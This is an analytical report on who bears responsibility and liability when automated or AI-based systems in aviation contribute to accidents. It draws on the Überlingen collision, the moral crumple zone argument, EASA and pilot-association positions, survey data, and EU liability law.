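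FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* lists two immediate causes from the report: controllers did not notice the conflict in time, and the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against the TCAS order. The investigators also criticised the management of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic provider. In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed the controller. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide and gave three managers suspended prison sentences. The court therefore held people further up the organisation responsible, rather than looking only for the last human error.

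ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must tell the controller as soon as they can. The controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Under the current rules, the controller also stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre, and resumes responsibility afterwards.

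These rules are a good model for a shared task because they give priority to one order and relieve the controller of a duty he or she can no longer perform. But they work only if crews follow them under pressure. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* describes a near-collision in June 2011 between a Germanwings Airbus and a business jet. One crew followed TCAS at first, then switched to the controller's instructions. The aircraft came within 0.6 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 50 feet vertically.

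A provider that introduces the AWARE tool would need an equivalent rule. If the controller tells an aircraft to turn left while the assistant is counting down to a right turn, it is probably safest for the controller's instruction to cancel every pending manoeuvre for that aircraft. TCAS should take priority over a controller because it acts only as a last resort, follows known rules and coordinates the two aircraft, but a learned system that handles routine conflicts should not yet have the same priority.

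### The moral crumple zone

The person closest to an accident can be blamed for it even when several organisations contributed to it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares that person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technological system at the expense of the human operator, who had limited control over it.

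One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out, but the control room had no direct indication of how much was left. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that had started automatically. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline attributed the accident primarily to human error. Managers had known for weeks about clogged filters and kept the reactor running. The presidential commission found systemic problems, but it also wrote that without the human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

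Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but argues that their mistakes followed from bad information and that blaming them drew attention away from the designers, managers and regulators. The operators overrode the automation and switched off equipment that was working correctly, so letting people override automation can add risk, even though a regulator may see it as a protection.

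Elish's article opens with an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. US investigators later found that the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her correctly, and that Uber had supervised its safety drivers poorly. The investigators also found that the car's safety driver had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

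The Uber case only partly supports Elish's argument. The driver had limited control over the software, but she could have watched the road. A moral crumple zone is therefore a reason to investigate the whole system, and it doesn't automatically excuse the operator. Elish also works from a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so her article can't show how often operators get too much of the blame. Blame sometimes shifts to the manufacturer, as it did from the pilots to Boeing after the 737 MAX accidents.

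An assessor can look for a moral crumple zone before an accident. Suppose tests show that one controller in ten is too slow to stop a bad manoeuvre in execution mode. If the operations manual makes the controller responsible for every manoeuvre, the provider is planning to blame controllers for failures it has already measured. The authority should refuse that wording until the provider changes the time limit or takes responsibility for manoeuvres that controllers could not have stopped.

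### Pilots' associations and partial authority

ECA and IFALPA's *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* proposes strict limits on what AI may do in flight. A system should offer the pilot options, never a single fixed outcome, and show how it selected them and its confidence level. The pilot should choose one option or none, and should be the one to start any action. These limits would rule out Level 2B systems but allow decision aids, and perhaps Level 2A systems that only carry out a pilot's choice.

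The associations' best argument is that liability may lead a pilot who shares a decision with a system to choose whatever is easiest to defend later, even if another choice is safer. For example, a captain might accept the software's choice of airport to avoid having to explain to an investigator why they rejected it. The associations also argue that people who remain accountable for an outcome need a matching degree of control over it.

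EASA partly answers this concern in Issue 02. At Level 2, the person oversees the system, can override it at any time and remains accountable for the operation. EASA considers accountability at Levels 1 and 2 unchanged from current practice. It also plans to exclude machine learning, at first, from functions whose failure would have the most serious consequences. EASA told Halldale that classifying systems by their authority lets low-risk uses advance faster while the most critical uses get stronger oversight.

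The pilots have the stronger argument at Level 2B, because EASA gives the person only partial authority there but leaves their accountability unchanged. The power to intervene in every action partly makes up for this, but only if the person can notice a bad decision and has time to stop it. EASA could require applicants to prove that the person can do so, or it could reduce the person's accountability for decisions the system makes alone.

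The associations' position is too strict for some emergencies. A pilot who has collapsed can't choose from a list, and a pilot about to collide with another aircraft needs one clear order, which TCAS already gives and pilots must follow. The associations could reply that their limits apply to AI, while TCAS uses rules that engineers can trace. That distinction is fair, but it concerns reliability and transparency and doesn't show that a person must make every decision.

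ECA leaves some room for compromise. It told Halldale that people must remain the "sole decision-making authority", but it based its warning against giving AI even limited authority on how mature the technology is now. Yi suggests dividing decisions into those the system may make, those a person must confirm, and emergency decisions that the system may make alone and people review afterwards. An assessor should ask which decisions fall into each category, because two systems at the same Level can have authority over very different decisions.

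### Whom aviation professionals would hold responsible

EASA's survey asked its 231 respondents about the loss of separation that followed the Digital Executive's failure. Respondents imagined that they were the human planner and chose one party to hold responsible and one to hold accountable. Berlenga reports these results:

| Party | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Air navigation service provider (the deployer) | 34.2% | 39.0% |
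| Designer of the software | 22.9% | 13.0% |
| Approval or oversight authority | 15.6% | 27.3% |
| Manufacturer of the software | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| Human planner (the end user) | 12.6% | 5.6% |

The service provider deploying the software came first on both responsibility and accountability, and the end user came last. However, the survey split the software's developer into a designer and a manufacturer. Together, these two received 37.7% of the answers on responsibility, slightly more than the service provider, and 28% on accountability, well behind it.

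Respondents could choose only one party, although several wrote that all the parties, or all except the planner, should share accountability. The question also put respondents in the planner's role and stated that the software had failed, which encouraged them not to blame the planner. The answers are therefore better evidence of what professionals consider fair than of how a court would decide. They differ sharply from the CAA's account of current practice, in which the controller is liable. One respondent feared that "any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine".

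Almost all respondents (98.3%) wanted regulation of accountability for highly automated and AI-based systems. More than a quarter would hold the authority accountable, although the law often protects regulators from claims. In 1984, for example, the US Supreme Court barred claims against the government over how the FAA had certified aircraft. An authority can still answer to the public through inquiries, audits and published reasons for its approvals.

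### Who pays for the harm

For most high-risk systems, the AI Act makes the provider responsible for design and documentation. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. These duties don't apply directly to an airline or air navigation service provider, but an authority could use them as a model for its own conditions. The Act does not give victims a right to compensation, so they have to rely on liability law.

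The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless, but must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

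Under the directive, if a defect in a conflict tool and a controller's mistake together cause an accident, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a passenger by blaming the controller. The manufacturer may still try to recover some of the money from others under national law. A service provider that develops a tool for its own use can count as the manufacturer.

Courts will have to decide what makes a learned system defective. Suppose a tool makes one error in 1,000 decisions, exactly as its developer stated. A passenger injured by one of those errors might argue that the public is entitled to expect better. The developer might reply that the safety assessment allowed for the error and relied on a controller to catch it. Since the directive takes foreseeable use into account, a display that predictably leads controllers to stop checking could also count as a defect. Test results on over-reliance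 may then become evidence.

Claims against a deployer are harder because they usually depend on proving fault under national law. A family might argue that a service provider gave one controller too much traffic. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims in different EU countries may therefore face different rules for similar accidents.

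Passengers on international flights, or their families, can often get compensation without first finding out whether the pilot or the software failed. Under the Montreal Convention, the airline must pay proven damages for a death or injury in an accident, up to 151,880 special drawing rights per passenger (roughly $200,000), whoever was at fault. Above that amount, it can avoid liability only by proving that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. The airline may then claim against the developer or the service provider, and a clear record of who had which task is useful in that claim.

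### Protecting people who report mistakes

Investigators learn about many errors only because someone reports them. To encourage reports, EU law on occurrence reporting requires a "just culture". This means organisations should not punish people for actions or decisions that match their experience and training, but they do not have to tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations.

The reference to training is important for shared tasks. Suppose a controller accepts a bad proposal after 200 good ones, and the provider never trained its controllers on the tool's errors. The mistake is consistent with the controller's training, and the provider should answer for the gap in that training. A controller who switched off a warning to avoid interruptions would be harder to excuse.

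An employer generally may not use a report against the person who made it, but EU law leaves national criminal law in place. Swiss courts convicted an air traffic controller over a 2013 near-collision in which nobody was hurt, and the supreme court upheld the conviction in 2019. Controllers who expect prosecution have a good reason not to report an error that only they noticed.

AI-based systems can log every proposal and how quickly the person accepted it. A prosecutor could use a two-second acceptance as evidence that a controller was careless. The same log might help the controller by showing that the tool displayed no sign of danger, or that ten other proposals arrived in the same minute. ECA and IFALPA want operational data protected from use in criminal or administrative cases against individuals, but also want reliable records of what the system displayed. A reasonable arrangement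 would keep the logs for safety investigations, give the person involved access to them, and require a court order for any other use. Authorities should settle this before the tool enters service, because people will change how they work once they know what it records.

### What remains unsettled at Level 3

EASA acknowledged in 2024 that its guidance would have to consider how giving a Level 3 system full authority affects accountability. In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA listed who remains responsible under advanced automation as a question for regulators to ask applicants, but did not answer it.

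Remote supervision is the easier case, because there is still a person who can act. But the supervisor can fairly be held responsible only for alerts that arrive in time and that they are free to handle. Suppose one person supervises ten aircraft, each aircraft raises an alert once every five hours on average, and each alert takes three minutes to handle. If the alerts are independent, about 9% of them will be followed by an alert from another aircraft before the supervisor has finished, which is more than one per eight-hour shift on average. Overlaps would be more common during storms and network failures, which can affect several aircraft at once. The operator should be held responsible for delays caused by overlapping alerts, because it chose how many aircraft to assign to the supervisor.

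Yi describes a harder case, in which a storm blocks an autonomous air taxi's route over a city while communications are failing and another aircraft enters the same corridor. The onboard AI, a remote operator and air traffic control might each have some claim to decide. Without a rule of precedence, they could repeat the conflict at Überlingen. If the communications link fails completely, only the onboard system can act, so the operator and the authority must approve its priorities in advance.

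When nobody supervises a flight, the rules on the pilot in command apply to no one. EU drone law offers a partial precedent. If a drone flies autonomously, with no remote pilot able to intervene, its operator must make sure that someone or something has each of the remote pilot's tasks and responsibilities. This puts an organisation in charge of the allocation, but it doesn't settle who is responsible if the operator followed its procedures and the software still caused a fatal accident.

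International nuclear liability conventions have a simpler rule that makes only the plant's operator liable to victims, even if a supplier caused the accident. In Level 3 aviation, this rule would give victims one organisation to claim from and stop companies from blaming a remote supervisor to avoid paying. The main objection is that software developers might take less care if someone else always paid. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by letting operators recover money from a developer whose software was defective, which the nuclear conventions mostly do not allow.
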